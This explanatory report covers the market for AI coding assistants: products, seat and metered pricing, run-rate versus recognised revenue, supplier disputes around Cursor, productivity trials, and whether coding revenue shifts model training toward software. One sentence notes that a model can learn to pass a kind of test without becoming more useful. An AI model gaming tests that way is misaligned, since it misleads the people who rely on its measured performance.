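# Coding assistant revenue and its pull on AI training

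## What is being sold, and what would it mean for sales to steer AI training?

A coding assistant uses a language model to help people write, change or check software. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Source code is text too, so the kind of model that answers questions in a chatbot can also write a function or find a bug. The best-known coding assistants are GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub; Cursor, a code editor with a built-in model; Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic; and Codex, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

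Within a few years these tools have become one of the largest commercial uses of language models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell them, train the models underneath them, and use the same models in their own research. These facts suggest that customer spending leads AI companies to train models to write software, and that models that do this well speed up the research that produces the next models. If so, the market for programming tools has some effect on how soon AI research can run with little human help.

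### Three kinds of product

Take an online shop with a bug: a customer who enters a discount code and then reloads the checkout page gets the discount twice.

With a completion tool, the developer does most of the work. She finds the function that applies discounts, puts her cursor inside it and starts to type a condition. The tool proposes the rest of the line, or the next few lines, in grey text, and she presses a key to accept. She has to know where the fault is and roughly how to fix it. Anthropic, which sells a rival kind of product, says in its *Introduction to agentic coding* that autocomplete tools, unlike agentic ones, suggest changes within a single file.

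A chat tool lets her start from the symptom, but she has to move information between the model and the software herself. She pastes in the function and describes what happens on reload. She gets back a corrected version and an explanation that the original code never checks whether the order already has a discount. She copies the new code into the software and runs the shop's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. She finds that the change has broken the refund page, so she pastes the error message into the chat and tries again.

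With a coding agent, the developer no longer has to carry code and error messages to the model. She types one sentence about the double discount and waits. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical sequence for a request to repair failing tests: run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. If something still fails, the agent repeats the loop, which is how it would find and repair the shop's refund page too. The model only produces text. A program called a harness runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results, so a single bug fix can take dozens of calls to the model. The developer then reviews the changes and accepts or rejects them.

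One product often contains all three. Copilot began inside the editor, but GitHub (2026) now describes it as a platform for long, multi-step coding sessions and says agent use is "becoming the default".

### Who pays whom

In the simplest case, a developer pays a monthly fee to the company that trained the model. Often her employer pays instead, and often there are other parties between the buyer and that company.

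The tool maker and the model developer can be different companies. Cursor, the standard example, sells its editor to developers and buys access to models from the companies that train them, including Anthropic. These wholesale purchases, known as API sales, are billed by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025) that Cursor was using Anthropic's models in mid-2025 while competing directly with Claude Code. Some of the money developers spend on Cursor therefore becomes revenue for both Cursor and Anthropic, and adding up the sales of every company in the trade counts it twice.

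AI companies can also sell their models through cloud providers. A bank that already rents servers from Amazon can buy Claude, Anthropic's model, through the same account. The cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest, and this channel brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. In *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), Reuters calculated from Anthropic's 2025 accounts that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of every dollar of these sales. Anthropic also pays the same cloud providers to rent the computers on which it trains and runs its models.

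### Seats and meters

Sellers charge for coding assistants in two ways. A seat subscription charges a fixed monthly price per user. Metered billing charges by the token for the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out.

Subscriptions suited code completion and chat because one user could consume only a limited amount, but agents can use far more. At an invented price of $5 per million tokens, a chat answer that uses 4,000 tokens costs two cents, while an agent session that uses four million tokens rereading files and test results costs $20. In an announcement that *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026) dates to 27 April, GitHub conceded that a quick chat question and an autonomous session of several hours could cost the user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the difference in cost. From 1 June 2026, GitHub kept its seat prices ($10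 a month for an individual on the basic paid plan, $19 or $39 per user for companies), but each price now buys an allowance of credits that users spend as they use tokens, except on completions, which don't use credits.

Metering moves the risk of a large bill from the seller to the buyer. The research firm SlashData surveyed 2,063 developers in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia, and 34 percent said that the difficulty of estimating a task's cost in advance limited how much they let an agent do alone. Heads of engineering told SlashData that developers often used up their token allowance before the period ended and then struggled to get more.

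A model developer can earn far more from metered sales than from subscriptions. Reuters found that about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by use, and $789 million came from subscriptions. Metered revenue rises as soon as existing customers use the models more, so a company with this mix has a direct interest in models that people trust with long tasks.

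### Run-rate and recognised revenue

Almost every headline figure in this business is a run-rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a year. The usual method is to multiply one month's sales by 12. Anthropic calculates its two kinds of income separately, multiplying the last 28 days of metered sales by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12, then adding the results. Willison (2026) recorded that formula in May from a Reuters column that relied on one unnamed person, and Anthropic's own later definition matches it. Under this formula, a company with $10 million of metered sales in the last 28 days and $5 million of subscriptions in the last month would report a run-rate of $190 million ($130 million plus $60 million).

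Recognised revenue is what a company booked in a past period under accounting rules. In a fast-growing business, it can differ widely from run-rate. If a tool maker sells $1 million in January, $2 million in February and so on up to $12 million in December, its recognised revenue for the year is $78 million, but its December run-rate is $144 million, or 12 times that month's sales. If the monthly sales had come in the reverse order, recognised revenue would still be $78 million, but the December run-rate would be $12 million.

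Anthropic's figures show the same gap. It reported a run-rate of about $81 billion as of 31 October 2026, but recognised revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter and $33.2 billion for the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Anthropic cautions that the run-rate comes from internal data that no outsider has verified, and that it is not a forecast. Still, the run-rate has some basis in recognised revenue. The Business Times, in *Anthropic’s potential record IPO draws orders for six times the shares available*, put it at about $71 billion at the end of September, which is close to the $68 billion that four quarters like the third would bring in.

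Mixing the measures can badly distort a calculation of shares. If the tool maker in the example had only one product, dividing that product's December run-rate by the company's revenue for the year would put its share of sales at 185 percent.

Revenue is also hard to compare between companies because Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, as an accounting professor explained to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. For sales through Microsoft's cloud, that share was 20 percent in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, so the same $100 would have added $20 to OpenAI's revenue.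 Both methods comply with American accounting rules, but the companies differ over which party counts as the seller. In September 2026 several outlets gave OpenAI's run-rate as $70 billion, a figure investors had received as an approximation of Anthropic's method. Mills reported that it was $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method.

### How a model gets its skills

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, and training is the process that sets them. It has two broad stages.

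In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, including code. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's numbers slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model broad knowledge but few working habits. If it were shown the report of the double discount, it might continue with a second bug report, because one bug report often follows another on the web.

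Post-training is the training that comes afterwards and shapes the model for particular work. Part of it is imitation, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to produce similar ones. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model toward those that scored well. For example, the model could try fifty repairs of the shop's bug, the test suite would run on each, and training would make the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts.

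At each stage of training, the developer decides how to divide limited computers and staff. It chooses how much code to include in the pre-training text, which tasks to build for reinforcement learning, and how long to train on each. Sales could steer training by influencing any of these choices. They could also fund more computers without changing the choices, in which case models would improve at law and chemistry as well as at software.

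### The argument in four links

The causal story makes four separate claims:

1. Software work brings in a large share of AI companies' revenue.
2. That revenue shifts training effort toward code.
3. The shift makes models better at software than they would otherwise be.
4. Those skills speed up AI research.

Any one of them can be false while the others hold.

The best evidence on the revenue claim would be a breakdown of sales by what customers did with the model, but such breakdowns are hard to produce. A company that buys tokens wholesale may use them for code, customer service or both, and a Claude subscription covers the chatbot as well as Claude Code. Published descriptions also tend to combine different uses. Hindustan Times's *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude "to write software and handle office work". IT之家's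 *Anthropic 招股书披露生态打法*, a Chinese account of the company's share prospectus, reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the top 5 percent of business customers using Claude Code, ranked by spending, paid about 20 times as much a month as a typical business customer without it. This doesn't show what share of revenue comes from coding, because it compares the biggest spenders in one group with a typical customer in another.

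Whether coding revenue shifts training depends on decisions inside companies. The most direct evidence would be how much computing time, how many researchers and how much purchased training material companies devote to code, and whether those amounts rose after coding sales did. Testimony from the people who set priorities would also help, as would comparing developers with different customers. If a company that earns most of its revenue from consumer chat subscriptions trains for code just as hard as one that earns most of its revenue from programmers, customers are probably not the cause. Concentration of revenue also matters, since a few large buyers can influence a developer more easily than millions of small ones. Financial Express reports that five customers supplied about 25 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The rival explanation is that developers favour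 code because it is easy to train on, which economists would call technology push rather than demand pull.

Even if developers did shift effort toward software, the shift might have made little difference. Models have improved at most things as developers trained larger ones for longer, and their software skill might have risen just as far without special attention. The most informative evidence would compare two versions of a model that differ only in how much code training they received, or compare progress in software with progress in fields that received no similar effort. It would also have to measure performance on real work, because a model can learn to pass a certain kind of test without becoming more useful to programmers.

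The final claim extends the argument from commerce to AI research. AI researchers write a lot of software, but they also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results, and customers with a shop to repair pay for little of that. Supporting the claim would require evidence that research itself is speeding up, such as more experiments completed per month or less time between an idea and a tested result. Figures on code alone would not be enough. Anthropic states in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, as Business Standard reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, and describes a feedback loop in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Anthropic made these statements while selling shares, and a count of contributions does not measure how quickly research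 advances.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post about the same prospectus, the blogger thezvi takes the company's core business plan to be "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. A developer with that plan would train its models to program well even if no customer asked for it. Evidence that coding skill speeds up AI research therefore weakens the claim that customers are the reason for the focus on code.

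## How did coding tools become such a large business?

In June 2021, GitHub opened a free preview of Copilot, a code completion tool that it later sold. Copilot could suggest entire functions, draft tests and show developers how to use unfamiliar software without a web search (GitHub, 2021). It ran on an OpenAI model called Codex, a name OpenAI reused four years later for its coding agent. A small group of testers used Copilot through an extension for VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor, and GitHub planned to charge for it if the preview went well (Visual Studio Magazine, 2021).

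More than 1.2 million developers used the preview of GitHub Copilot in its first year, according to Silicon Republic's *GitHub’s code-writing AI is now available for all developers* (2022). In June 2022, GitHub began selling Copilot to individuals for $10 a month or $100 a year, and kept it free for students and the maintainers of popular open source projects (GitHub, 2022). In December, it began selling seats to employers for $19 per user per month, which also included licence management, company-wide policy controls and privacy terms (GitHub, 2022).

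### From suggestions to whole tasks

Michael Truell and three fellow students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022 and launched Cursor in March 2023, according to *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, 鲍's history of the company for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. They set out to make a better version of the VS Code editor and took 12 months to reach annual sales of $1 million. Because they controlled the whole editor, they could let the model search a project, propose changes in several places and apply them directly, so developers no longer had to copy code between a chat window and their files.

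The value of such an editor depended on the model behind it, and models improved sharply in June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Anthropic's test, models had to fix a bug or add a feature in an open source project from a written description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64 percent of the problems, compared with 38 percent for Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model. Small gains in reliability matter a great deal in this work because errors compound. If a change takes five steps and one wrong step spoils it, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 95 percent raises the share of changes it completes from about a third to more than three-quarters.

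The Decoder reported that Cursor's annualized revenue grew tenfold to $500 million between November 2024 and June 2025. Better models probably explain part of that growth, but Cursor was also improving its editor over the same months, and sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

Anthropic then began selling its own coding agent, Claude Code, which it released as a research preview in February 2025 and made generally available in May. Claude Code first ran in a terminal, where programmers type commands. A developer could give it a bug report and get back a tested change. Customers paid by the token or through a Claude subscription. By mid-July they were downloading it three million times a week, six times as often as in June, and Anthropic put Claude Code's annualized revenue above $200 million.

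Large employers soon joined the individual buyers. Anthropic put Claude Code's run-rate revenue above $500 million in September 2025 and above $1 billion in December. Claude Code's customers by then included Netflix, Spotify, L'Oréal, Salesforce and KPMG, according to Карпова (2025) of the Russian site vc.ru. Copilot grew more slowly but had 4.7 million paying subscribers in January 2026, 75 percent more than a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *Satya Nadella argues that Microsoft's AI bet is paying off*.

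Claude Code had already set the standard when OpenAI released the Codex agent as a command-line tool in April 2025, according to Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026). OpenAI treated Codex as a research project and gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT. The tool worked poorly on Windows and had only about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026.

In February 2026 OpenAI released a stronger coding model and a desktop app that let one person supervise several agents at once. In April it let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer. By 2 June more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, over six times as many as in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Developers remained the largest group. About 20 percent of users did other office work, such as reports, spreadsheets and contracts, and their number was growing more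 than three times as fast as the number of developers.

In July, OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app beside a new agent for office tasks, ChatGPT Work, and began to report the users of both together, so its counts no longer covered only programmers. The combined figure passed 8 million within days, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, and reached 20 million in August. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) warns that the merger makes any comparison with Claude Code very loose.

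### Charging by the token

Cursor had trouble with flat fees a year before GitHub moved to metered billing. In June 2025 it introduced limits on its Pro plan with little notice, and developers complained of using up a month's subscription in three days. The company apologised in early July and promised refunds, but some customers left, according to Карпова.

GitHub's switch in June 2026 went further. A $10 subscription now buys credits for $10 of model use at listed rates. Previously, subscribers who used up their allowance could continue with a cheaper model. Now they have to pay more or stop when their credits run out. Employers can cap spending for a whole department. To soften the change, GitHub gave companies extra credits until the end of August, worth $30 a month for each $19 seat and $70 for each $39 seat.

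Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that every product the company sells by the user "will become a per-user and usage business", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI success is more about getting intense*. He said on the July 2026 earnings call that Copilot revenue had "accelerated over 60%" from one quarter to the next, but Microsoft gave no dollar figure (Microsoft, 2026). Usage-based billing can explain only part of this, since it applied in just the last month of that quarter, and Nadella also credited growth in business seats.

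Customers have found the new bills hard to check. In November 2026, OpenAI admitted that it had been undercounting use of its newest models in Codex. After the correction, subscribers using GPT-6.2 Astra used up their quotas 40 percent faster than the week before. Several called this a disguised price rise, according to Clubic's *OpenAI corrige une erreur et réduit votre quota Codex avec GPT-6.2*. In the SlashData survey that ITmedia reported, 15 percent of developers said they would move most of their work to another tool within six months if that made costs lower or easier to predict.

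### The sales and user figures

The table gives the main dated figures. All dollar amounts are run-rates.

| Product | Date | Figure | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | June 2022 | 1.2 million developers had used the preview | Silicon Republic |
| GitHub Copilot | January 2026 | 4.7 million paying subscribers | Nadella, in TechSpot |
| GitHub Copilot | July 2026 | 50 million users | Nadella, in Microsoft's transcript |
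| Cursor | November 2024 | about $50 million | worked out from The Decoder's tenfold rise |
| Cursor | June 2025 | $500 million | The Decoder |
| Cursor | end of 2025 | over $1 billion | 鲍 |
| Cursor | February 2026 | over $2 billion | Bloomberg, in The Indian Express (2026) |
| Cursor | June 2026 | $2.7 billion | unnamed reports, in 鲍 |
| Claude Code | July 2025 | over $200 million | Anthropic, in The Decoder |
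| Claude Code | September 2025 | over $500 million | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | December 2025 | over $1 billion | Anthropic, in Карпова |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | Anthropic, in Huxiu |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | over $14 billion | estimate by TickerTrends, in Huxiu |
| Codex | early 2026 | about 600,000 weekly users | Huxiu |
| Codex | June 2026 | over 5 million weekly users | OpenAI |
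| Codex and ChatGPT Work | July 2026 | 8 million weekly users | OpenAI's head of Codex, in 董 |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work | August 2026 | about 20 million weekly users | OpenAI's internal data, in Huxiu |

The $14 billion for Claude Code is the weakest number in the table. TickerTrends, a data-tracking company, started from the $2.5 billion that Anthropic disclosed in February and extended it with its own data, so an error in its method would grow each month. It also estimates that growth slowed in July. TickerTrends had no disclosed revenue for Codex, so it estimated OpenAI's sales to businesses and assumed that Codex accounted for 45 percent of them, which makes its $8.8 billion figure little more than a guess.

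Cursor's figures are firmer because they can be checked against its accounts. The company booked about $770 million in the financial year to January 2026, up from $32 million the year before, according to 鲍. That is consistent with a run-rate that passed $500 million in June 2025 and $2 billion in February 2026. The same article puts the $2.7 billion of June 2026 at about 14 times the level of a year earlier. That can't be right if Cursor had already reached $500 million by then, because the increase would be a little over fivefold.

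Copilot's 50 million users can't all be subscribers either, unless their number rose tenfold in six months.

### Why programmers bought first

Programmers' work suited language models unusually well, though the models could draft text for lawyers and marketers just as early. A software project consists almost entirely of text files, and an agent can read all of them. Comments or the record of past changes, stored in the same folder, often explain an odd line of code. A lawyer's work depends more on phone calls, what the client really wants, and documents in other people's offices.

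Programmers can also check the result quickly. Huxiu points out that they already had clear tasks, code and test results, so they could tell more easily than other office workers whether the AI had finished a job. In the online shop with the double discount, the test suite might take a minute to show that a repair broke the refund page, whereas a badly drafted contract clause may cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Quick checking makes an unreliable tool worth paying for, because a user who gets a wrong answer loses a minute and can ask again.

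Early subscriptions cost very little compared with developers' high wages. If a developer costs her employer $100 an hour (an invented but plausible figure for a wealthy country), a $19 monthly subscription pays for itself once it saves her 12 minutes a month. An agent that uses $500 of tokens a month has to save her five hours a month to break even.

Developers could also buy coding tools without their employer's approval. An editor extension takes a minute to install, and GitHub sold Copilot to individuals for six months before it had a version for companies. By the time an employer considered buying the product, some of its staff already relied on it. Cursor spread in a similar way. In June 2026 it had about one million daily users, 360,000 paid subscribers, and corporate customers such as British Airways, BP and Nokia, according to The Indian Express.

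The programmers who built these tools also used them all day. Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said at Copilot's launch in 2021 that hundreds of the company's developers were using it daily, according to Visual Studio Magazine. An engineer who gets a bad suggestion can start fixing the cause within an hour, while a company that makes software for lawyers has to recruit lawyers, watch them work and persuade them to explain what went wrong.

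These advantages gave programmers a head start, but other occupations share some of them. Office work on Codex has grown rapidly, which suggests that the same kind of agent can be useful in many jobs done with computer files. But checking a market analysis, for example, still takes an expert's time.

### Cursor and its suppliers

Cursor paid Anthropic and OpenAI market rates for their models, according to The Indian Express. For long periods, it spent more on serving customers than those customers paid, according to 鲍. Its trouble began when Anthropic started selling directly to the same developers.

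Anthropic can profit from a developer on whom Cursor would lose money. In an example with invented prices, a developer pays $20 a month for Cursor and uses $25 worth of Claude tokens, so Cursor loses $5. Anthropic's gross margin on direct sales was about 60 percent in mid-2025, according to The Decoder, so supplying those tokens costs it about $10. If the developer switches to a $20 Claude Code plan and works just as much, Anthropic makes about $10.

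Anthropic also relied on Cursor. 鲍 writes that one unnamed employee told reporters Cursor's purchases had supplied 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue at an early stage. That share can't have lasted through 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion, and 40 percent of it would be more than $1.8 billion, over twice Cursor's own revenue in roughly the same period. Cursor would have struggled to spend that much even if it was selling at a loss. The claim might be true of a short period when Anthropic was far smaller, but that employee is its only source.

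Cursor's employees described the company's relationship with Anthropic as "weird". According to 鲍, before Claude Code launched, Anthropic executives privately assured Cursor's managers that it was more of a research project than a major commercial effort. Two developers left the Claude Code team for Cursor in 2025 and then went back. Cursor's managers also knew that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, another coding start-up, while Windsurf was in talks to be sold.

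By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue was about $500 million higher than Cursor's. Cursor's reported share of the market for AI coding tools fell from 41 percent in June 2025 to about 26 percent in May 2026, while Anthropic's reached an estimated 50 percent. Cursor responded by training its own models, and in August 2026 it became part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI.

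OpenAI, Cursor's other main supplier, responded to the sale by giving notice on 28 August, two weeks after the purchase closed, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), xAI broke the terms by using the output of OpenAI's models to train its own. OpenAI's contract let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said Cursor would get no new models before the cutoff.

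OpenAI's threat to end Cursor's access to its models would have had a limited effect. Truell said that those models served about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and customers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, by contrast, promised more computing capacity for Claude models in Cursor, even though a rival AI developer now owned Cursor.

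OpenAI never carried out its plan to cut Cursor's access to its models. On 12 November it extended that access without setting a new end date, and on 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, as Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported. Two days later the companies announced a new agreement. It keeps OpenAI's models in Grok Build, adds OpenAI's most advanced ones and includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

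Neither company disclosed the price, and OpenAI didn't explain its change of mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling its shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI. OpenAI's reversal means that both it and Anthropic still sell models to a direct competitor.

### What buyers got for the money

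The early evidence came from GitHub, which sells Copilot. In December 2022, it told prospective business customers that Copilot wrote up to 40 percent of their code and helped people code 55 percent faster. The speed figure came from an experiment in which GitHub asked 95 programmers to write a small web server from scratch and gave Copilot to about half of them. The task was ideal for a completion tool because it was short and common and did not have to fit into existing code.

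A stricter trial suggested the opposite. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, most of which would take at most a few hours, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Anthropic's models of the time.

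*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes et al., 2025) found that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The developers knew their code so well that a model could add little, and many had little practice with Cursor. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a junior programmer would do in an unfamiliar project. The gap between the time developers thought they had saved and the time they actually took is a more durable finding, because most productivity surveys rely on people's own impressions.

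*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports METR's second trial, which used newer tools and a larger group. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included no effect.

METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because the trial had become hard to run. Some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on half their tasks. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it would have saved the most time. Others ran several agents at once, so the researchers could no longer tell how long a single task took. By early 2026, the 2025 slowdown was a poor guide to current tools, but METR had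 no reliable estimate to replace it.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases, the versions developers consider ready for users, by only 30 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If both percentages applied to the same projects, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before.

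Part of the explanation is that writing code is only one stage of making software. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the changes, test them with customers and release them. If writing takes 30 percent of the time between an idea and a release, an agent that cuts writing time by two-thirds shortens the whole process by only 20 percent. It may also lengthen the review, because there is more code to read.

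Metered billing widens the gap between what customers spend and how much software they produce. Customers pay for every token an agent uses, including tokens spent on failed attempts and discarded changes. Huxiu cites figures from Weave, a company that tracked Claude Code at more than 200 businesses in the first half of 2026, showing that the cost per user at least doubled while the number of active users tripled. Total spending must therefore have risen at least sixfold, probably more than the amount of software those businesses released.

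Such spending can still be rational. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, a developer costs about $16,000 a month, so $500 of tokens pays for itself if she becomes just over 3 percent more productive. A trial like METR's can't detect an effect that small. A count of releases also misses some benefits, such as a script that saves the accounts department an afternoon or a tedious clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done. But the buyer usually can't detect a 3 percent gain either, and METR's developers were wrong even about whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. An employer who relies on developers' impressions could keep paying for a tool that slows them down.

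The best-controlled evidence, METR's first trial, dates from when the market was much smaller. When METR published it in July 2025, Cursor and Claude Code had a combined revenue run-rate of around $700 million. By February 2026 that had grown to about $4.5 billion, and much of the increase came from agents that the developers in the trial never used.

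## How much of AI companies' revenue comes from software work?

The most reliable revenue figures in the AI industry come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times reported that Anthropic had $376 million of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, when it released Claude Code, and about 30 times as much in the second quarter of 2026. An amended filing in November listed revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.96 billion for the third, according to Financial Express.

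Press accounts of Anthropic's prospectus break down the company's revenue in several ways. Metered sales made up 79 percent of it in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions 21 percent, according to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. Government contracts brought in under 2 percent, and customers in the United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of sales in 2025. None of these accounts gives an amount for Claude Code or for coding overall. Financial Express lists Claude Code among the applications that earn the company money, along with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and Claude Science, but without figures. Investors would want to know how much Anthropic depends on programmers, so reporters would probably have published a coding figure if they had found one.

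### Claude Code's share

Without a breakdown, the best available method is to divide Claude Code's run-rate by Anthropic's run-rate at about the same date.

| Date | Claude Code | Anthropic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | over $1 billion | about $9 billion | 11 percent |
| February 2026 | over $2.5 billion | $14 billion | 18 percent |
| End of July 2026 | $14.35 billion (outside estimate) | over $65 billion | 22 percent |

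The sourcing gets weaker with each row. Anthropic announced the $1 billion itself, and the $9 billion comes from a Reuters report carried by CNA. For February, Anthropic disclosed the $2.5 billion, but the $14 billion comes from *Anthropic's $965B IPO* on AI Tool Briefing, an anonymous site. The July share combines an estimate by the data tracker TickerTrends, reported by Huxiu, with a company total that one unnamed person gave Reuters. The true share was about 17 percent if the TickerTrends estimate was a third too high, and about 33 percent if it was a third too low.

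February's official figure for Claude Code seems to be the latest. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, still gave the product's recurring revenue as $2.5 billion, "and growing", in its report for the second quarter of 2026.

In the table, Anthropic's run-rate rose by about $51 billion between February and July, and Claude Code's rose by about $12 billion, less than a quarter of the increase. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) gives a common account of the company's growth, describing a surge early in 2026 "on the back of" Claude Code. That account can be right only if much of the other $39 billion also came from people writing software.

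### The sales that Claude Code leaves out

Some of Anthropic's revenue outside Claude Code, its own coding product, certainly comes from software work too. Huxiu points out that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition, which makes another coding agent, all buy access to Claude for their own products. Anthropic counts those purchases as API sales, so Claude Code's share of revenue is roughly the minimum share that comes from software work.

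The missing sales were large in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* that most of the company's revenue came through the API in the middle of that year. At about the same time, Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* relayed a report that code-generation products were growing quickly and that many used Anthropic's models.

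Two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Together they paid about $1.1 billion. Claude Code must have earned less than that, because its annualized revenue didn't reach $1 billion until around November. If both customers made coding tools, Anthropic earned more from supplying them than from its own coding product, but they may equally have been large companies that used Claude for many purposes.

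Even the minimum estimate is slightly uncertain, because splitting the revenue from a Claude subscription between the chatbot and Claude Code requires judgement, and some customers use Claude Code to write documents or analyse data.

An upper limit is much harder to set because API customers can use tokens for any kind of work. If a quarter of the revenue outside Claude Code came from software work, software's total share in July 2026 would have been about 42 percent. If half of it did, the share would have been 61 percent. Both assumptions are plausible and fit the published accounts equally well.

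### OpenAI started with consumers

OpenAI had $13 billion of revenue in 2025, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, and most of its customers were not programmers. In late 2024, OpenAI told Bloomberg that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK.

Consumers still matter a great deal to OpenAI. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and almost 100 million of them pay at least $8 a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. At $8 each, they would pay nearly $10 billion a year, more than a quarter of the $35 billion OpenAI expects to take in 2026. The real amount must be higher because many subscribers have more expensive plans. OpenAI also sells advertising to reach users who don't pay, and this business had a run-rate of $1 billion by August 2026.

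TickerTrends guessed that Codex's annual run-rate was $8.8 billion in August 2026, when OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion. On that guess, Codex supplied about 22 percent of OpenAI's revenue, the same as Claude Code's share of Anthropic's. The match means very little, because the guess depends on TickerTrends' assumption that Codex supplied 45 percent of OpenAI's sales to businesses. If Codex supplied 20 percent of those sales, its share of OpenAI's revenue would be about 10 percent.

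Coding's share of OpenAI's revenue has probably been rising. OpenAI's revenue from business customers doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Hindustan Times, which attributes part of the increase to discounts meant to undercut Anthropic. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's managers named Codex as one cause of the company's recent growth. Still, OpenAI has almost 100 million paying consumers, who provide a large source of income that doesn't depend on software work. Anthropic has no equivalent source of that size.

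### What people use the models for

Other evidence comes from studies that sort conversations by subject. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Harvard classified about a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans and found that only 4.2 percent of messages concerned programming. In September 2025, Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how customers use Claude, found that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 36 percent of chatbot conversations and 44 percent of API traffic.

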